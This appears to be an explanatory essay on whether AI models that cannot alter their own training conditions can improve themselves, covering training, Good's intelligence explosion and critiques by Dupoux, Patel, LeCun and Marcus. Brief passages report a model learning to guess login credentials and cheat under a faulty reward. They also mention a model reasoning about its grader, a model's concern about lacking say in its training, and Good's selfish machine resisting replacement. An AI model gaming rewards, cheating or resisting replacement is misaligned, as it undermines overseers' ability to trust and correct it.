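# Whether a learning system that cannot alter its own training conditions is limited in its ability to improve itself

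## What are training conditions, and who sets them for today's AI systems?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and companies also use these models to write software and carry out experiments, including some on AI.

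A model's training conditions are its data, objective, network architecture, method of updating the weights, order of training and computing power, along with the tests that staff use to judge the result. People decide nearly all of these for today's AI systems, and the weights usually stay fixed once a company puts a model into service. Some researchers infer that such a system cannot improve itself very far. Others answer that it can improve through tools, by producing training data, or by doing the research that leads to the next model. The two groups often mean different things by "itself" and "improve".

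### From pretraining to use

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The first and largest phase of making a language model is pretraining. The network sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software looks up the token that really followed and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave that token a low probability. In the usual measure, the negative natural logarithm, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have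 lowered the loss, and it repeats this across the whole body of text. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the objective for this kind of learning as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\rm in}),\, x_{\rm tar}\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ is its weights, L is the loss, and D is the source of the data. A rule fixed in advance splits each sample x into a part given to the network as input and a part for it to predict. Training finds only θ. Everything else in the formula comes from outside, and so does the search procedure, which the formula leaves out.

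A network fresh from pretraining continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, the training that follows, changes this with worked examples or with reward. Worked examples give the model good answers to imitate. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, lets the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The quantity to maximize, following Dupoux and colleagues, is the total reward that the model can expect over an attempt, written out step by step:

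$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

Here π is the policy, the model's way of choosing an action in each situation, r is the reward at each numbered step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a programming task, the situation might be the files and error messages so far, the action might be the next command, and the reward might be one point if the finished program passes its tests.

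Much depends on r. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example of what happens when r is wrong. In some computer-use exercises, the scoring accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in exercises outside the training set. The training had worked well as measured by r, and people had to correct the measure. Staff audited every computer-use exercise and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

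GPT-6 Astra is ordinarily frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while people use it. New information goes into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The online listing *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts this window at 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels. Text in the window can change the model's answers considerably, but it does not change the weights. Conversations with users can still affect a model's weights through a further round of training, which OpenAI runs. The company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, subject to users' settings.

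### Who decides each condition

As far as the companies' own publications show, staff make the final decision on every training condition, though AI systems contribute much more to some conditions than to others. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on its own research, describes a rough division of labor in which people supply the goal and Claude increasingly finds the method.

AI involvement is easiest to document for the training data. OpenAI's staff chose the sources for GPT-6 Astra, which include public web archives, the company's own web crawler, private collections from partners, and examples written for the purpose by experienced professionals. Earlier models also played a large part. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data, alongside specialized models used where examples were scarce. AI classifiers may also help screen out illegal material. The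 model in training has a narrower role. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts at exercises it did not choose, so its behavior determines which successes and failures it can learn from.

Staff also set the objective and the reward. At Anthropic, post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a document the company wrote. Hired workers compare answers and state which they prefer. Another language model or a fixed program often does the scoring. A program that runs tests is a verifier, a check that does not rely on the model's own opinion. OpenAI describes its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra as extending from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The model being trained may well work out that a grader exists. Anthropic found that early in reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of the long programming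 exercises, although the instructions had not mentioned one. Knowing about a reward can help a model game it but does not give the model authority to change it.

Research staff choose the architecture and update method, and companies disclose little about either. All current frontier models use the Transformer, a network design that Anthropic describes as the kind of idea that arrives years apart. Between such ideas, researchers test many small changes. AI agents now run a good share of these tests, but people still mostly decide which changes to test.

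The order of training covers which phase follows which and what to do when a run goes wrong. Dupoux and colleagues describe the usual sequences as recipes that experts settled by trial and error. They argue that this is part of a wider pattern in which learning is outsourced to people. However, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI calls that model its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for the release, to track patterns during training and to propose fixes. This is probably the closest any public record comes to a model taking part in its own training. But people directed the work, and they used early versions of the model to improve later ones. OpenAI did not report how many of the proposed fixes it adopted.

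Management decides how much computing power is available for training, because it requires money and buildings. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. AI systems can make some decisions about how to use machines a company already has. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of processors to match traffic during its own launch, but those processors were serving users, not training a model.

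Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, then makes a final judgment about the version it plans to release. It also uses other models as judges. For the September release, an instance of the older Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the company's alignment assessment. At regular intervals during post-training, Anthropic put 41 questions to the unfinished Mythos 5.1, with a note explaining that the company could not commit to acting on the answers. In separate interviews, the model raised the concern that it has little say in how it is trained or deployed. It also warned that training may have shaped what it reports about itself, which makes its reports hard to assess. The note is stronger evidence that the model has little say, because it shows that Anthropic is not bound by the model's answers.

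### Four meanings of "self"

Whether GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself depends on what counts as the self, and people who argue about self-improvement use "self" to mean at least four things.

In the narrowest sense, a system improves itself by changing its weights. A frozen model by definition cannot do this while in use, but researchers have methods for updating a model's weights during use instead of keeping them frozen.

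One can also treat a model and its harness as one system. The harness is the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a working loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that an agent can inspect and edit its own harness. A model that saves a note on how it solved a problem and reads it the next week has changed the combined system without changing its own weights.

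The "self" in self-improvement can also be defined more widely, as the line of successive models. A successor is a later model that an earlier one helped to train, as GPT-5.6 did for GPT-6 Astra. Training on GPT-5.6's output counts as self-training only if the two models are treated as versions of the same system. Anthropic uses this wider sense of "self" when it defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says has not happened yet. The term can also mean, more broadly, a process in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next, and that meaning is more convenient here.

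The broadest definition of the self in "self-improvement" is the whole company, including its staff, models and machines. A company sets its own training conditions. Nobody disputes that it can improve, so the more interesting question is how much of the work still depends on people. As models take over more of that work, the boundary between them and the company may also get harder to draw. The statistician I. J. Good described a similar problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), writing that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many.

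Whether a system can alter its own training conditions depends on what counts as the system. A model with frozen weights cannot, and adding a harness does not by itself change that, since an agent can rewrite its tools and notes without any control over a training run. A line of models partly can, because earlier models supply data, grades and repairs for later ones, though people approve the plan. The company that trains the models can alter the conditions. An argument that goes from frozen weights to a forecast about AI progress must therefore also show why these larger systems cannot keep improving.

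### Three kinds of improvement

"Improve" can also mean different things. A model may produce a better answer, for instance by checking a calculation and correcting it. It may gain a lasting ability, or it may become better at bringing about further gains. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, learning Welsh gives a model a lasting ability but doesn't help much with training the next model, whereas learning to find faults in training runs does.

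How long a gain lasts depends largely on where it is stored. Chen and colleagues observe that a revised answer is lost when the episode ends, weight updates made during use typically last for a session, and changes to a harness can accumulate indefinitely. Changes made in a training phase persist in the weights.

The ability to make further gains gets so much attention because gains can compound. A system that starts at 100 on some scale of ability and gains 10 points in every round of work reaches 200 after ten rounds and 600 after fifty. If each round instead adds a tenth of the system's current ability, it reaches 259 after ten rounds and about 11,700 after fifty. Real research may not follow this pattern, since later gains may be harder to find, and progress can slow even while the system keeps getting better at looking for them.

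All of this assumes some way of telling better from worse, which Chen and colleagues include in their definition of self-improvement. They distinguish bounded refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, where it also changes the standard or the process that improves it. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern bounded refinement, although they know about work inside leading companies only from what those companies publish. Improvement can still compound under a fixed standard, since a system could become steadily better at designing models while people kept the same tests.

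### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument about compounding gains comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

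At each step of this argument, a machine designs a better one and can itself remain unchanged. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but his argument did not require any of them to edit itself while running. In the earlier essay, he proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He brought in self-modification separately, because a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. People could let such a machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

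A limit on what a frozen model can do to its own weights therefore does not refute Good's argument. Its extremely strong premise is more open to challenge. The machine must beat people at every intellectual activity, including choosing which designs are worth trying, and Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgment when it has to choose goals. Good's 1962 essay also guessed wrongly that all this would happen in 1978. Finally, turning a design into a machine requires someone to supply the data and processors and start the training run, and in 2026 the companies still control all three.

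## What is the argument that AI systems cannot direct their own learning?

The fullest version of the argument comes from Dupoux and colleagues, whose March 2026 paper compares AI systems with children and animals. Emmanuel Dupoux is a cognitive scientist at Meta. His coauthors, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, are computer scientists who were also at Meta when they did the work. (LeCun has a separate case against training on text alone.)

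Dupoux and colleagues start from a toddler with a new toy. The child may handle it at random, copy a playmate, follow a parent's instructions, or sit back and imagine what the toy could do, and nobody has to tell the child when to switch. An AI model depends on engineers to make those switches. Once in service it learns "essentially nothing", and if it meets conditions that its data did not cover, experts have to gather new data and train it again. Dupoux and colleagues therefore call its learning "outsourced". A bigger training set would not remove the need for the experts, because real life keeps producing rare cases and keeps changing.

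They argue that current systems lack three abilities that are common in animals: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. They propose a design that would have all three.

### Systems A, B and M

System A learns by observation. Six-month-old infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialized in human faces, simply from what they have seen. Pretraining a language model is also System A learning. This kind of learning works well with huge amounts of data, but the network cannot work out which data it needs next. Learning only from observation also makes it hard to distinguish causes from correlations.

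System B learns by action. Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling, standing and wobbling until something works, rather than by studying adults. In AI this is reinforcement learning, which can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated. But it needs a very large number of attempts and a well-specified reward, which everyday settings seldom offer.

System A can give System B a compressed description of the situation and a prediction of what each action would do, which lets B plan instead of trying actions blindly. System B can collect better data for System A, as a baby does by turning its head toward a face. The game-playing program MuZero already combines a learned model of its world with a learned way of acting, and plays at a superhuman level. But engineers fixed in advance when each part learns and when it runs.

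System M, for "meta-control", is meant to take over that scheduling. Dupoux and colleagues write it as a policy,

$$\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$$

where s^m is the current set of internal signals and a^m is a switching action. Some of the signals describe the state of learning, such as prediction error, uncertainty or novelty. Others come from built-in detectors for important things in the surroundings, such as a direct gaze or a steep drop, or from the body, such as low energy or pain. The switching actions open and close data paths. They connect the camera to System A, or System A to System B, turn learning on or off in either one, set an internal reward, or replay stored experience. System M never processes the images or motor commands themselves. It works like the controller of a computer network, which directs the traffic along one route or another.

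### A robot that watches and then tries

The paper's main example is imitation, because it requires constant switching between watching and doing. Dupoux and colleagues do not specify the exact rules for switching, but under plausible rules, a robot learning to fold towels would go through roughly the following process.

At first the robot just moves its arm around near a towel. System M sends the movements and camera images to System A, which learns to predict what each movement does to the cloth. A's prediction errors are large to begin with, and M passes them to System B as a reward, so B chooses movements whose results A cannot yet predict. As A's predictions improve, the reward gradually disappears.

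Then a person comes in and starts folding a towel. When a built-in detector registers the person, M stops the arm, points the camera at the person and opens the path from the camera to A, which infers the person's actions from the changes in the towel.

The robot cannot copy these actions directly, because it has grippers instead of hands and watched the person from a different viewpoint than it will have when it acts. The paper calls this the retargeting problem. System A can either learn which of the robot's movements correspond to the person's or ignore the hands and treat each stage of the towel's folding as a goal. M then connects A to B, and B tries to reach the first stage. If a corner keeps slipping, the error stays high, and M has the robot either watch again or replay its failed attempts without moving its arm.

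Robotics companies currently avoid most of the retargeting problem by having a person steer the robot's own arms by remote control, so the recorded data are already commands the robot can use. This works, but people must demonstrate each new skill this way. Newer methods start from ordinary video of people and still need some of these demonstrations, but fewer.

### Evolution in a computer

The three systems are hard to start up. System A needs data from B's actions, B needs A's perceptions to act sensibly, and M needs trustworthy error signals from both. Animals get round this by being born with a nervous system that evolution has already shaped, and Dupoux and colleagues propose to do the same with two nested loops of optimization:

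$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\; B_0,\dots,B_K)$$

$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \mathrm{Env})$$

φ plays the part of a genome. It specifies the starting state of Systems A and B and all of System M. The inner loop is one simulated life, in which A and B learn step by step from an environment, Env, under M's direction. When the life ends, a fitness function L scores it. The outer loop then adjusts φ so that later lives score better. People would write only the fitness function and the environments, and the outer loop would do everything else that engineers now do by hand.

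The method is hard to carry out because the outer loop gets only one data point from each whole life. It therefore needs millions of lives, each with millions of data points of its own, or at least a trillion data points in total. The paper proposes starting with simple, predictable environments and making them harder over time.

Dupoux and colleagues report no experiment. They call the design a blueprint, say that nobody has yet integrated the pieces into an autonomous learner, and think that broad systems of this kind are probably decades away. Researchers have already given models some control over their own data and updates, but Dupoux and colleagues regard methods that adapt a model during use as minor variations on a rigid system. One test they propose is to compare how many attempts a system and a person need to learn an unfamiliar video game.

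### Data that people did not write

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two well-known reinforcement learning researchers, attribute the problem mainly to the data. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that a model trained to imitate people will learn roughly what people already know. Human ratings do not fix this if raters judge an answer without seeing its results, since they will mark down a good idea that looks wrong. Silver and Sutton give the example of a model trained only on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago, which might well explain a physical problem by spirits. Correcting that explanation would take experiments rather than more of the same text.

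Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions. An agent that tutors students in a language could get its reward from their exam results, and one that does materials science could get it from the measured strength of a sample. Somebody still has to decide which measurements matter, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward. If a user wants to get fit, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human guidance could then direct a great deal of learning.

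Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This counts against the view that a system must control its own training conditions to improve a lot. Engineers chose AlphaProof's learning method, reward and formal language, but it still went far beyond its human examples because the proof checker reliably identified correct proofs.

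Most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the experience of deployed agents, points out that such agents collect vast amounts of experience without any automatic signal of whether their actions achieved what the task required. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same lack of reliable rewards and tests a method in which the agent proposes actions and learns from the situations that follow, without any reward. In the terms of Dupoux and colleagues, System B is gathering data for System A. The shortage of good rewards is therefore serious, but it doesn't rule out learning from experience.

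Silver and Sutton are also much more optimistic about timing. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation. They define learning more loosely too, counting both changes to an agent's weights and adaptation based on feedback still in its context.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar complaint after trying to use the models. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. The models were mediocre at these jobs, which would have mattered less if they had improved with practice, as a human editor does.

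Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. The teacher sends the student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel did find that models improved within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of a shared essay, the model's suggestions for the next one got better, but the model lost this improvement when the session ended. Summaries preserved only part of it. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

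Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes a later, sharper version of Patel's argument. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued that this practice was pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't.

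A third possibility is that enough practice beforehand, together with a long context, does most of what learning on the job would do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, leaned that way when Patel interviewed him in early 2026. According to thezvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei thought the lack of humanlike learning was an interesting puzzle that probably didn't matter, and placed in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

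The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, doubted that the difference was fundamental. He argued that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each example, he said, but they were improving at both.

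### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for a limit on self-improvement runs roughly as follows.

1. A deployed model has fixed weights, and it does not choose its data, its objective or its way of learning.
2. A model cannot gain a lasting new ability unless its weights change.
3. So a deployed model cannot gain lasting new abilities by itself.
4. Whatever a model cannot do for its own learning, people must do.
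5. So AI systems cannot improve far unless people do the improving.

None of these writers presents the argument in quite this form. Dupoux and colleagues support the first three steps and describe the fourth as the current situation. They conclude that AI systems are not autonomous learners, which is a weaker claim than saying there is a limit on how good AI can become.

The first step holds for ordinary commercial use, but it is less clear that every lasting ability has to be in the weights. Whether a model's saved notes amount to a new ability depends a good deal on the task. Written instructions may be nearly all that a programmer needs to work on an unfamiliar code base, but they are nearly useless for learning to play the saxophone. Patel made a similar concession in 2025, expecting summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere because so much of that work is already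 text.

The serious gap is in the step that brings in people. "Outsourced" means that the work of learning happens outside the model, but a human doesn't have to do that work. Another model could, and to some extent this already happens, since earlier OpenAI models wrote part of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. The first three steps are about one model during its period of use, while the conclusion also covers its successors. The conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that only people can do the outside work, which the first three steps don't support.

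Dupoux and colleagues say that machine learning already has an evolutionary loop of research teams, publications and shared code, in which researchers, engineers and students act as System M. If AI agents did that research, they would be doing System M's job for the next model, even if no model ever learned anything while in use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, made this reply to Patel in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI could automate programming and then research, an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive within the year. Greenblatt likewise expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

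Patel has since adopted this view. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. In that November essay, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. Patel now expects faster progress from one model to the next, but has kept the original complaint about each model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot be Patel's video editor.

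The new forecast depends on AI research being unlike video editing. Researchers can measure much of their progress automatically, for instance by the loss on held-out text, and a better learning method tends to help with many tasks at once. The Transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which is ordinary work for machine-learning researchers. This work is also a large part of what Dupoux and colleagues say developers have outsourced, so an agent good at machine learning might be able to take it over.

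Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining a measure that a system cannot game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel's answer is convincing for pretraining loss, but less convincing for the other proposed measures, such as how fast a system masters a new video game. That speed is easy to score, but somebody has to decide that it is the right measure and notice when a system has learned to do well on it without learning much else.

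One could also repair the original argument by assuming that good AI research itself requires the kind of learning Patel finds missing, including months spent developing a sense of which ideas work. Then no model could do the research well enough to produce a better one without people, so the limit on each model would also limit the whole series of models. But fixed weights do not establish that research requires this kind of learning. Forecasters still disagree widely about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than half, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

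### A learner with a fixed controller

In the design that Dupoux and colleagues propose, a system can learn for itself without controlling all of its training conditions. In the formulas for the two loops, Systems A and B have an index that goes up with each step of the agent's life, but System M has none because it stays the same from birth to death. They propose that M's core rules be "hardwired", like a table that sets when to explore, plan or act. The agent doesn't choose its fitness function either.

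They admit that this may seem extreme, given that people pick up new ways of learning at school. They reply that schooling can work through a fixed controller, which only has to detect that someone is teaching and send the lesson to the parts that learn. If they are right, people are autonomous learners who invented writing, schools and experimental science without ever being able to rewrite their own System M.

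The proposed agent has a fixed controller, but it is still very different from a frozen model because nearly everything else in it keeps changing throughout its life. The disagreement is therefore about which conditions can stay fixed, and for how long, without limiting the learner. The agent's controller improves only between generations, which is also when a line of language models gets new training methods.

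## Why do Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that scaling transformers is enough?

LeCun's second objection to language models would hold even if they could choose their own data. He thinks predicting text is a poor way to learn how the world works, and that a bigger network will not change this. He wants a different kind of neural network. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need to be combined with ordinary programming that uses explicit rules. Both doubt that scaling, which means giving a model more weights, data and computing power, will lead to human-level AI.

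### What scaling laws predict

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. In "Maria filled the kettle because she wanted tea", the vector for "she" can take in information from "Maria". The result for token i is a weighted average:

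$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here v_j is the information available from token j, d is the number of entries in each of the vectors q_i and k_j, and a_ij is large when those two vectors match. Training adjusts the weights that produce q, k and v. It can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors and makes very large transformers practical.

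In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss of these networks falls as they grow. As the podcast CoRecursive sums it up, test loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters (another word for weights). For computing power C, the law is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with α at about 0.05. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. The gains on this curve never stop, but each one costs more than the last. Later versions of the law add a constant that no amount of computing can remove, because some text is unpredictable for anyone.

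The scaling law predicts only the loss, not which abilities will appear at a given loss, and it assumes that the training method stays the same.

### LeCun's case for world models

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the limits of language models at length. James Manyika is a senior executive at Google, and LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which he started after leaving Meta.

LeCun first argues that nobody can predict the physical world in full detail. Unpredictability causes little trouble with text, because the network chooses among perhaps 200,000 tokens and can give each one a probability. But a small color image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible values, and nobody knows how to compute a useful probability for each of them. Some researchers cut video into pieces and predict the pieces as if they were words, which LeCun says doesn't work that well.

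Scientists get round the problem by leaving things out. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun wants networks to find such descriptions for themselves. His design, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), has an encoder that turns an observation into a shorter description and a predictor that works only with descriptions. In simplified form, training minimizes

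$$\big\|\, \mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\, a) - \mathrm{Enc}(y)\, \big\|^2$$

where x is the present observation, a is an action and y is what happens next. In a video of a ball rolling under a tree, the encoder can keep the position of the ball and drop the flicker of the leaves, which no predictor would get right anyway. The error would also be zero if the encoder gave every observation the same description, so the training has to include something to prevent this "collapse".

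LeCun uses the term "world model" for a predictor that takes an action as input. A system with a world model can plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to its goal. LeCun argues that people use this ability in situations they have never met before, and that a pure language model lacks it because it produces one token after another without searching. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He also objects, as in his paper with Dupoux and Malik, that training can never cover every case. He says the model produces nonsense in cases outside its training.

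The evidence for LeCun's alternative is still limited. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command that it had not seen before. But planning with such models still works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

### A child's terabytes

LeCun often supports his case by comparing a large language model's training data with what a child sees. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which at three or four bytes a token is roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. So a small child has taken in about as much raw data as the model, and almost none of it was text.

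Comparing the bytes a child sees with the bytes in a language model's training text is a good answer to anyone who thinks the model has seen far more of everything than a person has. The comparison can't show much more than that, because bytes measure the amount of data and not how much there is to learn from it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, points out that a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, so a model's loss can be used to correct the figure for text. One of OpenAI's recent models has a loss of 0.76 nats per token, or about 1.1 bits, on the company's own code. If all text were that predictable (ordinary prose is less so), 25 trillion tokens would contain about 3.4 terabytes of information that a good predictor could not have predicted. Nobody can make the same correction for the child, because we have no comparably good predictor of what a child sees. That correction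 could be enormous, since the view of a nursery wall hardly changes from one second to the next.

Children born blind receive almost none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, but they still learn that objects fall and that other people have plans. They also handle things and move around, so their learning fits LeCun's emphasis on action better than his argument about the amount of data.

The training data have changed too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times a four-year-old's waking life. At LeCun's rate of 2 megabytes a second, that would be about 7,200 terabytes. If the amount of data determined understanding, the model should understand the physical world far better than any child. LeCun can reply that the model learns from video in the wrong way and cannot act on what it sees. This may well be right, but it relies on his argument about prediction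 rather than his comparison of data volumes.

### Robots and drivers

In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun still considered language models a dead end. In Seoul on October 12, he said the next breakthrough in AI would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald story. He said language models do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. But nobody has built a robot that can do tasks without any training, or a car that drives itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

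Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

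The simulated humanoid is the harder result for LeCun to explain, because these models were not built around a JEPA-style world model. Training on text, images and video evidently taught them something usable about bodies and movement. But the model also failed 39 times, even though a simulation is easier than a real kitchen. The factory result is impressive engineering, but a success rate doesn't measure how much practice a machine needs, which is LeCun's complaint.

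LeCun is clearly right that people learn to drive with far less practice than machines. One Florida driver passed the test after 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions more in simulation. But Waymo's system is not a language model and it learns from driving, so replacing text with experience isn't enough to make a machine learn as quickly as a teenager.

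### What Marcus meant by a wall

In March 2022, Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in the magazine Nautilus. According to a columnist for the Argentine news site Infobae, Marcus proposed combining deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, with symbolic AI, an older tradition in which people write explicit rules for a program to follow. He rejected using either one alone, the columnist wrote. Such hybrid systems are called "neurosymbolic". The essay did not predict that AI would stop improving.

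In May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a graph showing that the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about sixteen hours. Marcus responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 2022 essay had been about the limits of pure scaling. He objected that the graph required models to succeed only half the time and covered only software tasks. He also thought that much of the recent progress had probably come from symbolic tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models.

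In June, Anthropic published its essay on how far Claude was speeding up the company's own research. Marcus replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that the company had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He conceded that the progress was real, that AI was a useful coding tool and great at some kinds of code optimization, and that Anthropic's argument for slowing down AI research deserved consideration. He also marked recursive self-improvement as "achieved", but only by defining it as a coding tool that people can use. Anthropic's definition is much stronger because it requires full autonomy.

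Marcus denied that any of this was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do on its own anything a human can. He wrote that getting there would take new ideas as well as better code. He credited the gains to "harnesses and symbolic tools" rather than pure scaling. In his view, pure deep learning had "largely hit a wall" and neurosymbolic AI was rescuing it. He did not argue in the reply that AI systems cannot help find the new ideas.

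Marcus's position had become harsher by November. In an interview that the Spanish commentator Gustavo Entrala published on November 7, Marcus said that nobody merely enlarges language models any more, and that companies hide this because a simple story attracts money. The Infobae columnist disputes that companies hide it, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about their harnesses. The columnist also quotes Marcus calling the additions "patches" and saying that the field has to start again from scratch. That is a much more negative judgment than his talk of a victory in June, although someone could think both that symbolic tools have rescued deep learning for now and that they will still fall short of general intelligence.

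The second November appearance, on CNBC, was mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He still considers the models unreliable and doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. Large investor losses would be weak evidence of what the models can do, but they could leave companies with less money for training.

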